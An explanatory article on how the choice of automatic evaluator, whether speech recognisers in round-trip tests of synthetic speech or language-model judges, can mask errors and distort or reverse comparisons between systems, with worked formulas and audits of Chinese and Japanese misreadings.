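# How the Choice of Automatic Evaluator Affects Comparisons of AI-Generated Outputs

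## What is an automatic evaluator, and what does it mean to call one strong?

An automatic evaluator is a model that scores the output of another model. Speech synthesisers, chatbots and image generators produce far more output than people could review, so developers use other models for most of the scoring, with speech recognisers for audio and language models for text. The model being scored is called the system under test. Its score should depend only on that system, but it also depends on the evaluator.

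A synthetic voice reading a Chinese news script that mentions the Il-76, a transport aircraft, may read the hyphen as a minus sign and say "Il negative seven six". A listener would notice the mistake at once, but a speech recogniser may still transcribe the name correctly. A program that compares the transcript with the script then finds no error and gives the voice a perfect score. *ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors* (Luo and Wan, 2026) found dozens of such cases in an audit of Chinese news speech.

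### Scoring speech by transcribing it

The arrangement in that example is the round-trip test. The tester gives a text to a speech synthesiser, runs a recogniser on the resulting audio, and compares the transcript with the original text. The usual measure of the difference is the word error rate, which researchers first used to grade recognisers. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain the calculation. A program finds the smallest number of single-word changes that separate the transcript from the reference text, and then computes:

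word error rate = 100 × (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ (words in the reference text)

In one recorded phone call, the speaker's 13 words included "phone upstairs", which a speech recogniser turned into "form of stores". In total, the recogniser substituted six words, inserted three and dropped one. Ten errors over 13 words give a word error rate of 76.9%. The rate can exceed 100% because the recogniser can insert any number of extra words. For Chinese, researchers usually count characters instead of words.

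Before counting errors, testers usually normalise both texts. They remove "um" and "uh", standardise contractions, and write "$100" as "one hundred dollars". This makes sense for grading a speech recogniser, because spelling conventions shouldn't count as errors. It is riskier for grading a synthetic voice, because different pronunciations can look identical in writing. For example, Chinese speakers say "13-11" one way when it is a snooker score and another way when it is a range.

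When researchers grade a recogniser, they trust the human transcript and test the machine. In a round-trip test, they trust the recogniser and test the voice, so the error rate mixes the mistakes of both. The recogniser can add errors by garbling a good recording. It can also cancel out the voice's mistakes, as with the Il-76, producing a masked error, which is a real defect in the output that the evaluator's result does not show.

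The Blizzard Challenge, a long-running contest for speech synthesisers, tested intelligibility by having people transcribe what they heard. In *Confidence Intervals for ASR-Based TTS Evaluation*, Taylor and Richmond (2021) ran an open-source speech recogniser on the contest's English intelligibility tests from 2011 onwards. Its error rates were more reliable than those of the online volunteers and of the speech experts, most of whom were not native speakers. It also sorted the competing systems into statistically distinct groups much as paid listeners in a laboratory had done. The significance tests began to settle only at 400 to 800 stimuli, but Taylor and Richmond concluded that, with enough stimuli, a recogniser can be more reliable than people.

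*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction between reliability and validity from measurement theory in the social sciences. Reliability concerns random error, meaning whether the same procedure gives the same result again, while validity concerns systematic error, meaning whether the score tracks what it is supposed to measure. A speech recogniser that always transcribed "Il negative seven six" as the correct aircraft name would be perfectly reliable but useless for catching that mistake. Taylor and Richmond studied sample size with semantically unpredictable sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless, so the surrounding words give little help in guessing a word. Words in a news script are much easier to guess from context.

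### How a recogniser combines sound with expectation

A speech recogniser can write something other than what the speaker said because it weighs the sound against how probable the words are. In the classical account, which Aalto University's *Speech Recognition* sets out, an acoustic model estimates P(O|H), the probability of the sound O if the speaker said the words H. A language model estimates P(H), the probability of those words before the sound is considered. The recogniser picks the H with the largest product, P(O|H) × P(H).

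To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the sound of a misreading fits "negative seven six" ten times better than it fits the aircraft's proper name. Suppose also that, in a sentence about military transport, the language model assigns the proper name a probability a thousand times higher. The product then favours the proper name by a hundred to one, so the recogniser writes the proper name. The recogniser is working as designed, and dictation users want this behaviour because most odd-sounding words in dictation are slips or noise.

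Many modern speech recognisers have no separate language model, and the network itself learns which text is likely. In an encoder-decoder system such as OpenAI's Whisper, an encoder turns the audio X into internal representations, and a decoder writes the text one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a transcript is the product of terms p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X), so each token depends on the audio and all the tokens before it. Jurafsky and Martin describe such a decoder as essentially a language model conditioned on sound. *Advances in Joint CTC-Attention based End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) also notes that a model that conditions on its earlier predictions can learn language.

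A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) recogniser labels every short slice of audio with either a letter or a blank, then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks. The sequence "d i i · n n · n e r r", with dots for blanks, becomes "dinner". The probability of a label sequence is the product of terms p(aₜ | X), so each label depends only on the audio, not on the earlier text. *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR* (2021) notes that CTC therefore cannot model language dependencies between tokens.

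Roughly, a CTC recogniser writes down what it receives and a decoder writes down what makes sense, but a system described as CTC may not behave this way. Engineers commonly add an external language model to a CTC recogniser, a step that Jurafsky and Martin call essential, and this makes the output depend again on which word sequences are likely. CTC labels are also independent of each other only given the audio, so if the encoder takes in the whole recording, the surrounding speech can still influence every label. A transducer is a hybrid that joins a CTC-style acoustic model to a small network that conditions on the text so far, partly so that it can transcribe live speech without giving up context.

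A speech recogniser's learned expectations can also lead it to transcribe words that have no basis in the audio. Whisper's developers, quoted by Jurafsky and Martin, found that early versions wrote plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers, because so many training transcripts contained such names. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists further failures in recognisers built on large language models, including unwanted translation, unsupported repetition, and carrying out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it. The same expectations can therefore hide a voice's mistake in one recording and cause the recogniser's own mistake to be counted against the voice in another.

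### Scoring text with a language model

A round-trip test has a known correct text to compare against, but a chatbot's travel essay doesn't, and counting the words it shares with a reference essay is a poor measure of its quality. For years researchers paid people to rate such answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, used language models as the raters, called judges, and checked their verdicts against human ones.

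Zheng and colleagues describe three ways to use a language model as a judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This suits close contests, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for six systems to 190 for twenty. In single-answer grading, the judge scores each answer separately. This scales better because each answer needs only one judgment, but it can miss small differences. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes. Reference-guided grading adds a solution to the prompt and can be combined with either format. Grading without a solution is called reference-free. Chehbouni and colleagues also list a format in which the judge evaluates a whole list of answers together.

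To test the idea, Zheng and colleagues had six chat models answer 80 two-turn questions. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with the judgments of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. On the first turn, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters slightly more often than they agreed with one another. The rates were 85% and 81% without ties, and 66% and 63% with ties included.

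That result rightly did a lot to make people take judges seriously, but it is an average over easy and hard pairs. Agreement was close to 100% when the two models differed greatly in quality and about 70% when they were nearly equal, where chance would give 50%. People who run comparisons often want to separate two good systems, which is where this judge was weakest. The paper also examined whether judges favour an answer for its position, its length or its author.

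Both arrangements are now routine. Luo and Wan describe the round-trip test as widely used, and by 2022 a contest for noise-removal software was ranking entries partly by how well a recogniser transcribed the cleaned audio. Judges have spread even faster. Chehbouni and colleagues count thousands of related papers and argue that judges are being adopted faster than they are being checked. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing pipelines either treat a judge's output as ground truth or try to correct it with rules of thumb, such as asking the judge the same question several times in different words.

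### Three meanings of "strong"

A "strong" automatic evaluator can mean one with any of at least three abilities. The first is tolerance, the ability to produce the same result from damaged input as from clean input. The second is knowledge of the task, such as being able to solve the maths problem whose answers it is grading. The third is discrimination, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, which is the purpose of an evaluator. Tolerance and knowledge of the task often help an evaluator discriminate, but people tend to wrongly assume that they always do.

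Tolerance of errors helps when the errors are irrelevant to the task. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested four judges on detecting social bias in text altered with typos, informal spelling and broken punctuation. The alterations were meant to preserve the meaning, though no human check confirmed that they did. The fragile judges began to find bias in neutral responses, and these false alarms outnumbered the opposite error by as much as 120 to 1. The robust judges' verdicts mostly stayed the same, which makes them clearly better for this task. If the task were grading spelling, however, a judge that ignored typos would miss the errors it was supposed to grade. The recogniser in the Il-76 case has the same problem, because its tolerance ruins its ability to tell things apart.

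An evaluator can also know how to solve a problem and still misgrade answers to it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions with pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. They found that the answers it was shown could mislead it even on elementary problems that it solved when asked separately. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out its own solution before grading, the failures fell to 6. The failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate step, without seeing the answers, and was then given its own solution as a reference.

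*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap across several judges. On problems that a judge could solve, it still picked the worse of two answers 14% to 37% of the time, depending on the judge, where guessing would give 50%. Knowledge still helped, since the better solvers in the same experiments were the better judges on average, and all the models converged on an accuracy of around 95% when the prompt included the true answer.

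Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar split between averages and single questions. Across their 11 judges, those that answered better also judged better. But on single questions, whether a judge answered correctly was only weakly linked to whether it graded someone else's answer properly, after controlling for whether that answer was correct. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and dataset. Part of the reason is that the judges were lenient, and on average the share of answers they marked as correct was between 11 and 22 percentage points too high. A lenient judge will grade most correct answers properly even when it can't answer the questions itself.

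In practice, people rarely measure any of the three abilities and go by the model's size instead. Size is a tolerably good guide within a single model family. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) trained judges from one family, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and their scores on four benchmarks for judges rose steadily with size. Size is a poor guide across families. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates how sharply each judge discriminates, and rates some very large models as mediocre and some mid-sized ones as sharp.

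A judge's accuracy can depend more on the subject being judged than on the judge's size. *SLMJury* (2026) compared 16 judges on eight benchmarks. A judge with 14 billion parameters matched the trusted verdicts almost 90% of the time, and one with 4 billion came within two percentage points of it. The top judges scored 92 to 97% on maths but only 76 to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. A single score for a judge's strength would hide this gap between subjects, which is several times wider than the gap between the two models.

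A judge that scores well on a benchmark may not do as well at the task it is used for. In *EvoLM* (2026), a model learns both to answer questions and to write the criteria by which a separate, fixed judge scores the answers. Larger judges applied the criteria more faithfully, and accuracy on one benchmark rose from 34.0% for the smallest judge to 62.3% for one with 14 billion parameters. But the best trained model, which scored 69.3%, was trained with a judge of only 1.7 billion parameters. Models trained with larger judges scored 66.5 to 69.0%. The 0.3-point lead is too small to justify preferring small judges, but the larger judges' much higher accuracy did not produce a better trained model. *EvoLM* tentatively suggests that the larger judges could work with vague criteria, so training put less pressure on the model to write precise ones.

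## How do an evaluator's mistakes distort a comparison between two systems?

An evaluator that marks each output right or wrong can make two kinds of mistake. It can accept a wrong output, as the speech recogniser did with the Il-76, or reject a correct one. Its false acceptance rate, a, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false rejection rate, r, is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Apart from sampling noise, these two rates and the system's true accuracy, p, determine the score the tester sees.

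That score, q, is the share of all outputs that the evaluator marks correct. A share p of the outputs really is correct, and the evaluator accepts 1 − r of those. The other 1 − p is wrong, and the evaluator accepts a of those. Adding the two gives:

q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and note that q equals p for every value of p only if the evaluator makes no mistakes. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the formula also covers pairwise comparisons, where p is the share of contests in which people prefer a given system.

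### When the mistakes are the same for both systems

Suppose that system A is correct 80% of the time and system B 70% of the time. The evaluator accepts 30% of wrong outputs and rejects 10% of correct ones, whichever system wrote them. A then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, and B scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. A still leads, but by 6 points instead of 10.

The formula rearranges to q = a + p(1 − a − r). Subtracting B's score from A's removes the first a, which leaves:

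measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − r)

Here the factor is 0.6. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes the evaluator as a linear filter on the true gap. The factor is Youden's J, an old measure of diagnostic tests, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. Any evaluator that does better than guessing therefore keeps the two systems in the right order if its error rates are the same for both. If a and r add up to more than 1, the evaluator is worse than guessing, so the factor is negative and the order flips.

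A smaller gap is harder to tell apart from luck, but a tester can make up for this by using more questions. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the usual 5% significance level, using separate questions for each system. By the standard calculation, the tester needs about 290 questions per system with a perfect evaluator and about 810 with this one. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the factor that shrinks the gap. Fiedler derives the same growth for the variance of a gap corrected for the evaluator's errors.

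### When the mistakes depend on the system

Now suppose that B's wrong answers are more plausible than A's, so the evaluator accepts 60% of them. Nothing else changes.

| System | Truly correct | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a = 0.30 | 80% | 72% | 6% | 78% |
| B, a = 0.30 | 70% | 63% | 9% | 72% |
| B, a = 0.60 | 70% | 63% | 18% | 81% |

B now scores 3 points higher than A, although it is actually 10 points worse. In this example, B overtakes A once the evaluator's false acceptance rate on B passes 50%.

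Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the net error in each system's score as a(1 − p) − rp, where p is the share of outputs that are correct, a is the share of wrong outputs the evaluator accepts, and r is the share of correct outputs it rejects. The error in the measured gap between two systems is the difference between their net errors. When system A's net error is −2 points and system B's is +11, the gap is off by 13 points, so A's true lead of 10 points appears as a deficit of 3.

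When two systems are close in quality, a small difference in the evaluator's error rates between them can reverse the comparison. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a product change that raises true quality from 63% to 65%. The judge accepts 5% of wrong outputs from both versions and rejects 10% of correct outputs from the old one. If it rejects 13% of correct outputs from the new version, measured quality falls by 0.25 points, and the team drops a real improvement. Adding test items would make the team more confident in this wrong conclusion.

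An evaluator's error rates can differ between the systems it judges, sometimes by a lot. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On maths problems, one judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. That judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but the same pattern appeared with nearly every judge. Weak models tended to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while strong models more often carried one early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument.

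This pattern would usually exaggerate the better system's lead rather than reverse it. If A had the 83% rate and B the 32% rate, with r still at 10%, they would score about 89% and 73%, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 16. The order would flip only if the evaluator scored the weaker system more leniently, perhaps because that system writes convincingly even when its reasoning is poor.

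Fiedler found that two judge models reversed the true ranking of two systems. On multiple-choice biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with a known answer key, Gemma 3 12B got 76.6% right and Qwen 2.5 7B got 71.8%, a lead of 4.8 points for Gemma 3. The judges then read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Gemma 3 trailed Qwen by 12.7 points when Mistral Large judged, and by 11.5 points when Gemma 4 31B, a later model from the same family as Gemma 3, judged. Neither confidence interval was close to zero.

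The main cause was that Mistral Large rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's. Some of those rejections may have been fair, since a model can reach the right letter by bad reasoning. But a tester who wanted to know which model answers more biology questions correctly would still have picked the wrong one.

Evaluator error is a confound only when it depends on the system. A confound is something that changes along with the factor under study, so that nobody can separate their effects. If a and r are the same for both systems, the evaluator's errors shrink the gap between the scores, but the gap that remains still comes from the systems. If a is higher for B, the evaluator is more lenient toward B, and a tester who sees only 81% and 78% can't tell whether B is better or the evaluator is easier on it. Epidemiologists call this kind of error differential misclassification,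 and Crayton traces the algebra back to work on medical data from the 1950s.

### Saturation

An evaluator that passes nearly everything has a false acceptance rate (a) close to 1 and a false rejection rate (r) close to 0. The factor 1 − a − r then approaches 0, and every system scores close to 100%. Lee and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the judge marks every response correct and the score is 100% whatever the true accuracy.

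A judge that falls somewhat short of that extreme can still be nearly useless for comparisons. If it has the 83% false acceptance rate from the maths experiment for both A and B, and never rejects a correct answer, A scores 96.6% and B scores 94.9%. The tester would need about 2,200 questions per system to detect the true 10-point difference reliably. Two high, nearly equal scores can mean that both systems are excellent or that the judge misses most of their mistakes.

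Saturation also becomes more likely as systems improve. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted almost all of the correct answers from strong generators, but also accepted many more of the wrong ones than they did from weaker generators.

### Cancellation

False acceptances raise a score and false rejections lower it, so a score can be accurate even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong. The two errors cancel exactly when p = a ÷ (a + r), which Lee and colleagues put at 75% for the evaluator in the worked example. That evaluator moves every score 40% of the way towards 75%, raising scores below that point and lowering those above it. The gap between two systems therefore shrinks, as when 80% becomes 78% and 70% becomes 72%.

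A's score of 78% is close to its true accuracy of 80%, but out of every 100 outputs, the evaluator rejected 8 correct ones and accepted 6 wrong ones. Anyone who used the individual verdicts, for example to choose which outputs to keep, would be relying on 14 wrong verdicts per 100 outputs.

On Fiedler's engineering questions, a real judge's mistakes also cancelled out for one system but not for another. Mistral Large scored Qwen 2.5 at 38.3%, almost exactly its true 38.0%, even though it rejected an estimated 35% of the correct answers and accepted an estimated 20% of the wrong ones. That is about 13 mistakes in each direction per 100 answers. A tester who checked only the average would have trusted this judge. But it scored Gemma 3 at 47.6% against a true 39.3%, which increased Gemma's lead over Qwen from about 1 point to about 9.

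Errors can also cancel between systems. On law questions, Mistral Large scored both models about 39 points too high, giving 72.3% to one that was right 33.4% of the time, but the measured gap was 2.5 points, close to the true gap of 2.6. If the judge had treated both models alike, its poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones should have shrunk the gap to under half a point. Its error rates differed slightly between the models, and this difference happened to restore the gap. Fiedler rightly calls this luck. The second judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones but ranked the two law models in the wrong order, though the interval for its measured gap just included zero.

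### Why high agreement with people rules none of this out

Developers usually defend an evaluator by reporting how often it agrees with human labels. This agreement rate shows how often the evaluator is wrong, but not in which direction it errs or which system its mistakes favour.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how far an evaluator's errors can distort a comparison when only its rate of agreement with people is known. If an evaluator agrees with people on 85% of each system's outputs, 15% of its verdicts are wrong. One system's score could be 15 points too high, if all the errors are false acceptances, and the other's 15 points too low, if all are false rejections. Agreement of 85% therefore guarantees the right order only when the true gap is more than 30 points. Leading models often differ by a few points, and guaranteeing their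 order would require agreement of around 99% for every model. This is a worst case, and real errors are rarely so one-sided, but the agreement rate alone can't show how close an evaluator is to it.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that an accurate judge can rank systems backwards. For example, suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 95 right, and its answers are used as the answer key. One system answers all 100 questions correctly, so it disagrees with the key on the judge's five mistakes and scores 95%. A second system gets 97 right, and the judge also made its three mistakes. It disagrees with the key only on the judge's other two mistakes and scores 98%. The worse system scores higher, even though 95% of each system's answers are graded correctly.

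High agreement is an especially poor test for saturation. If a system is right 95% of the time, an evaluator that accepts everything agrees with people on 95% of the system's outputs but can't detect any difference in quality. Statisticians try to correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, the set of two-turn questions that Zheng and colleagues used.

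The evaluator with the highest agreement can be the worse choice for comparing two systems. Collot and colleagues describe two judges that flag policy violations, tested on a set where about 8% of the responses were violations. The first judge was right 90% of the time and the second 85%, but the first caught only 57% of the violations while the second caught 76%. Most responses were harmless, so the accuracy score depended mainly on not flagging those. Because it missed more violations, the first judge preserves only 49% of a true difference between two models, compared with 61% for the second.

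Crayton showed that an automatic scorer can agree closely with reference labels overall and still distort a comparison. The study compared prompts, but the same algebra applies to systems. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that did not exist, and the scorer flagged responses that asserted invented facts. It matched the reference labels on 92.4% of a balanced sample, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. On 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised invented claims by 9.3 percentage points over a neutral prompt when measured with the scorer. When measured with the reference labels, the rise was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reference labels came from another language model, and the samples were small enough that the spread in false alarm rates could be chance.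 The overstatement of 7 points is better supported, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

An evaluator can often disagree with individual votes and still identify the system that voters prefer overall. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges decide 4,000 contests between chatbot answers, each of which one user had voted on. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed only modestly with individual votes, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. Yet on the 23 pairs of systems where the voters had a clear favourite, each of these two judges picked that favourite 22 times. Single votes are noisy, and most of the disagreement averaged out. By contrast, GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically significant verdict on 14 of those pairs and picked the voters' favourite on only 7 of them. For 16 of the 23 pairs, even the largest samples, of up to 100 verdicts, did not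 reliably identify the voters' favourite.

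## How can a strong speech recogniser hide errors in synthetic speech?

The misread Il-76 is typical of the speech errors that a recogniser hides. The synthesiser reads a term wrongly but fluently, and the recogniser writes the term's usual form, which is easy to predict.

When a synthetic voice misreads the score "13-11" in a Chinese snooker report, a strong recogniser can hide the error. A newsreader would say *shísān bǐ shíyī*, where *bǐ* marks a score. Luo and Wan found a synthetic voice saying *shísān zhì shíyī*, where *zhì* marks a range, as in "pages 11 to 13". Only one syllable was wrong and the rest of the report was about snooker, so the recogniser still wrote the correct score.

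A recogniser may also hide an error when it converts spoken words into their standard written form. A synthetic voice misread the V in the membership name "88VIP" as the symbol for volts, saying "eighty-eight volts, I, P", but the recogniser still wrote "88VIP". Context may have had little to do with this. Because "88V" is the standard way to write "eighty-eight volts", a recogniser could register every sound correctly and still produce the membership name.

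Luo and Wan attribute the hidden errors in scores and model names mainly to the recogniser using context to recover the intended words, and many of those in units and membership names to it converting speech into standard written form. Dictation software normally makes such conversions. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared eleven dictation recognisers and found that they differed in how they wrote numbers, and that clean-up settings produced the message the speaker meant rather than every word. Some cases could have either cause. A recogniser that writes "Il negative seven six" as "Il-76" may be using the military context, or it may be writing "negative" as a minus sign, which looks the same as a hyphen.

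### The audit of Chinese news speech

Luo and Wan used a program to search 108,124 Chinese news scripts from NetEase Cloud Music, where they work, for text that a voice could easily misread, such as scores, aircraft models and technical units. They combined 155 of the resulting cases with 45 invented ones to make a benchmark of 200, then picked 110 high-risk candidates for a listening audit. They chose these partly by the type of text and partly by signs of possible masking, such as a transcript that looked right although the audio was suspect.

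A reviewer listened to each recording and judged whether the voice had read the risky text correctly before looking at the transcripts, because someone who has just read "Il-76" may be more likely to hear it. A second reviewer checked all 110 verdicts. A blind relabelling of 30 cases produced the same label in 23 cases and the same answer on whether the error was masked in 27.

The main synthesiser was Xiaomi's MiMo. Luo and Wan then ran a second one, CosyVoice, on the same 110 texts.

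| Outcome | MiMo | CosyVoice |
|---|---|---|
| Misread, and masked | 46 | 51 |
| Misread, and exposed by the transcript | 9 | 27 |
| Read correctly | 55 | 30 |
| Reviewers could not judge | 0 | 2 |

MiMo's 46 masked errors included 20 sports scores, 10 power or energy units and 9 military models.

These counts somewhat overstate how many errors a tester would miss, because Luo and Wan called an error masked if at least one of their recogniser set-ups wrote the expected text, whereas a tester would normally use only one. The default set-up alone would have hidden 34 of MiMo's 55 misreadings. Another MiMo model, given a stricter prompt that discouraged tidying up the transcript, still hid 27. For CosyVoice, a MiMo recogniser hid 37 errors and Whisper-small, one of the smaller Whisper models, hid 36, but both hid only 22 of the same errors. Small recognisers can evidently mask errors too, and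 different recognisers mask different ones.

The result of 46 out of 110 shows that masking exists and what it looks like. It doesn't estimate how often masking happens in ordinary news speech, because the pool was deliberately filled with difficult text and suspected masking.

The audit shows how masking could distort a comparison, because MiMo's lead over CosyVoice looks much larger when the masked errors are left out. CosyVoice had 27 exposed errors and MiMo had 9, a threefold difference. Listeners heard 78 errors from CosyVoice and 55 from MiMo, which is about 1.4 times as many. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Luo and Wan chose the pool for the MiMo audit and used a different mix of recognisers for CosyVoice.

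A separate experiment on the 200-case benchmark compared each original script with a version that spelled out the intended reading of the risky text. A listener found that MiMo read 88.9% of the risky passages correctly from the original scripts and 95.0% from the rewritten ones, a gain of 6 points. The round-trip test measured a gain of about 3 points with the default set-up and 17 points with a strict prompt. The test correctly showed an improvement in every set-up, but the size of the measured gain depended heavily on the prompt.

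The round-trip scores in that experiment were also much lower than the listener's. With the strict prompt, the original scripts scored only 61%, so the recogniser's own mistakes on correct speech outweighed the misreadings it hid. *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) found such mistakes on rare words, which recognisers often missed even in human recordings.

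### Cutting away the sentence

If context hides a misreading, removing the context should reveal it. Luo and Wan cut the risky passage out of each of MiMo's 46 masked recordings and transcribed the short clip by itself. This exposed the error in 18 clips, so their audio had contained evidence of it. Another 12 clips still produced the expected text, 13 produced no output, and 3 produced something else. In the exposed cases, the score "21-17" was transcribed with the word for a range, and the aircraft's name became "Il negative seventy-six".

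The aircraft clip also helps distinguish the two possible causes. If the recogniser always turned "negative" into a minus sign, the short clip should have produced "Il-76" as well. It wrote the word out instead, which suggests the surrounding sentence had mattered.

However, the full recordings and the clips did not always go through the same recogniser set-up, which could explain some of the change. Luo and Wan therefore repeated the test using only Qwen3-ASR, which had masked 19 of the 46 errors in full sentences. In the clips, it exposed 12 of those 19 and still masked 7. The sample is smaller, but the result is cleaner and supports the idea that context hides many of the errors. The recogniser may have converted the remaining 7 into standard form, or the clips may still have contained enough context to suggest the correct word.

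The recogniser returned no text for 13 clips, which limits what the main test can show. Of the 33 clips that did produce text, 18 exposed the error, just over half. The other 13 don't show whether context had hidden the error, and a recogniser that often returns nothing would be a poor replacement for the ordinary round-trip test.

*I Know You're Listening* (Tuttösí, 2025) tested a synthetic voice on 72 English phrases whose context gave no clue to the target words, so that "peel" was as likely as "pill". Whisper got 21.4% of the target words wrong, compared with the 5 to 10% Tuttösí expected for that model. With the voice's normal timing, 71% of those errors swapped one vowel of a similar pair for the other. Some of the words were unclear to people too, since native English listeners in a related test identified the voice's "fool" only 32% of the time. In a more informative sentence, Whisper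 might well have transcribed the word correctly from context, which would have hidden the defect.

### Why Paraformer hid fewer errors than Qwen3-ASR

Luo and Wan also ran two openly available recognisers on all 97 recordings with masked errors, 46 from MiMo and 51 from CosyVoice. Qwen3-ASR, which is built on a language model, produced the expected text for 40 of them. Paraformer did so for only 2 and produced a wrong or non-standard form for 88.

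The contrast fits the account of recognisers that write one token at a time. Paraformer is non-autoregressive, meaning it predicts a transcript's tokens in parallel instead of conditioning each one on the text already written. Luo and Wan also ran it without an external language model. It should therefore have been less prone to replace an unusual reading with a likely one.

Two recognisers are too few to establish that a stronger decoder hides more errors. Besides their decoders, Qwen3-ASR and Paraformer differ in many ways, including their training and how they write numbers and units. Luo and Wan tried to check the effect of number formatting by switching Paraformer's formatting option on and off, but none of the 220 transcripts changed, so the check could not isolate the effect.

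The choice of recordings also limits the comparison. All 97 contained misreadings that another recogniser had already masked, so 40 out of 97 is not Qwen3-ASR's general false acceptance rate. None contained a correct reading of the risky text, so Paraformer's result does not show how often it would reject correct speech. A recogniser that garbled every number would also have recovered very few of the expected forms.

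A larger comparison found a much smaller difference between types of recogniser. Michot, Hürlimann and colleagues (2024), in *Error-preserving Automatic Speech Recognition of Young English Learners' Language*, recorded 85 hours of Swiss schoolchildren speaking English, with every language error marked in the transcripts. They expected CTC recognisers without a language model to preserve more of the errors than Whisper's encoder-decoder models. Whisper Large lost 47% of the marked errors and XLSR-1B, the best of the untuned CTC models, lost 44%. This difference is negligible, since results varied by about 3 points between groups of children. Both figures include words that the recogniser misheard or left out, as well as those it corrected.

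Training made a clearer difference. Michot and colleagues tuned a CTC model with 300 million parameters on transcripts that preserved the children's mistakes, and it lost 38% of them. When a child wrongly said "have", Whisper Large changed it to "has" 23% of the time, XLSR-1B 5%, and the tuned model 1.5%. But all three usually wrote "the" when a child said "de", and the tuned model did so most often, at 95%. A recogniser can keep one kind of error and hide another, so a label such as "strong" or "CTC" is a poor guide to which errors it will miss.

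### Misreadings that Japanese spelling hides

Pronunciation errors are especially easy to mask in Japanese because many words written in kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese, have more than one reading. The characters 市場 are read *shijō* for a financial market and *ichiba* for a marketplace. If a synthetic voice uses the wrong reading in a finance report, an accurate transcript can still contain the right characters. English has the same problem with "lead", which is spelled the same in "lead pipe" and "lead singer" but pronounced differently.

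In *Reading-Level Verification of Kanji Words in Japanese Financial Speech Synthesis*, Zhang (2026) tested this by making synthesisers misread words on purpose. Zhang wrote two sentences for each of 30 financial terms and replaced the term with a phonetic spelling of a plausible wrong reading. Three cloned voices produced 180 misreadings. The checking program transcribed each recording with Whisper, converted the transcript and the original script into kana (Japanese phonetic characters), and compared the two.

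The check missed 38 of the 180 misreadings, or 21%. In 36 of those, Whisper had written the expected kanji. Converting the transcript into kana could not reveal the error, because the program worked out the pronunciation from the characters rather than the audio. Because Zhang determined the misreadings before seeing any transcripts, the 21% is closer to a real false acceptance rate than anything in Luo and Wan's audit. But it applies only to words Zhang chose because they are easy to misread. The check also rejected 44% of the correct readings.

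The check missed errors most often in common terms. It caught only one of six misreadings of 相場, a word for market prices, and two of six for 市場. It also missed 31% of misreadings that changed only a detail of the sound, such as the voicing of a consonant, compared with 17% of those that used a different reading of the characters. A recogniser that weighs the sound against the probability of the words would be expected to produce both patterns.

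Zhang also found an error that the recogniser alone did not cause. The synthesiser's text-processing software chose the wrong reading of 大勢, which means an overall trend in financial news but can also mean a crowd. The checking program used the same software to work out how the script should sound, so its reference contained the same mistake. In two of six recordings, Whisper wrote the correct characters, the software misread them in the same way, and the error passed.

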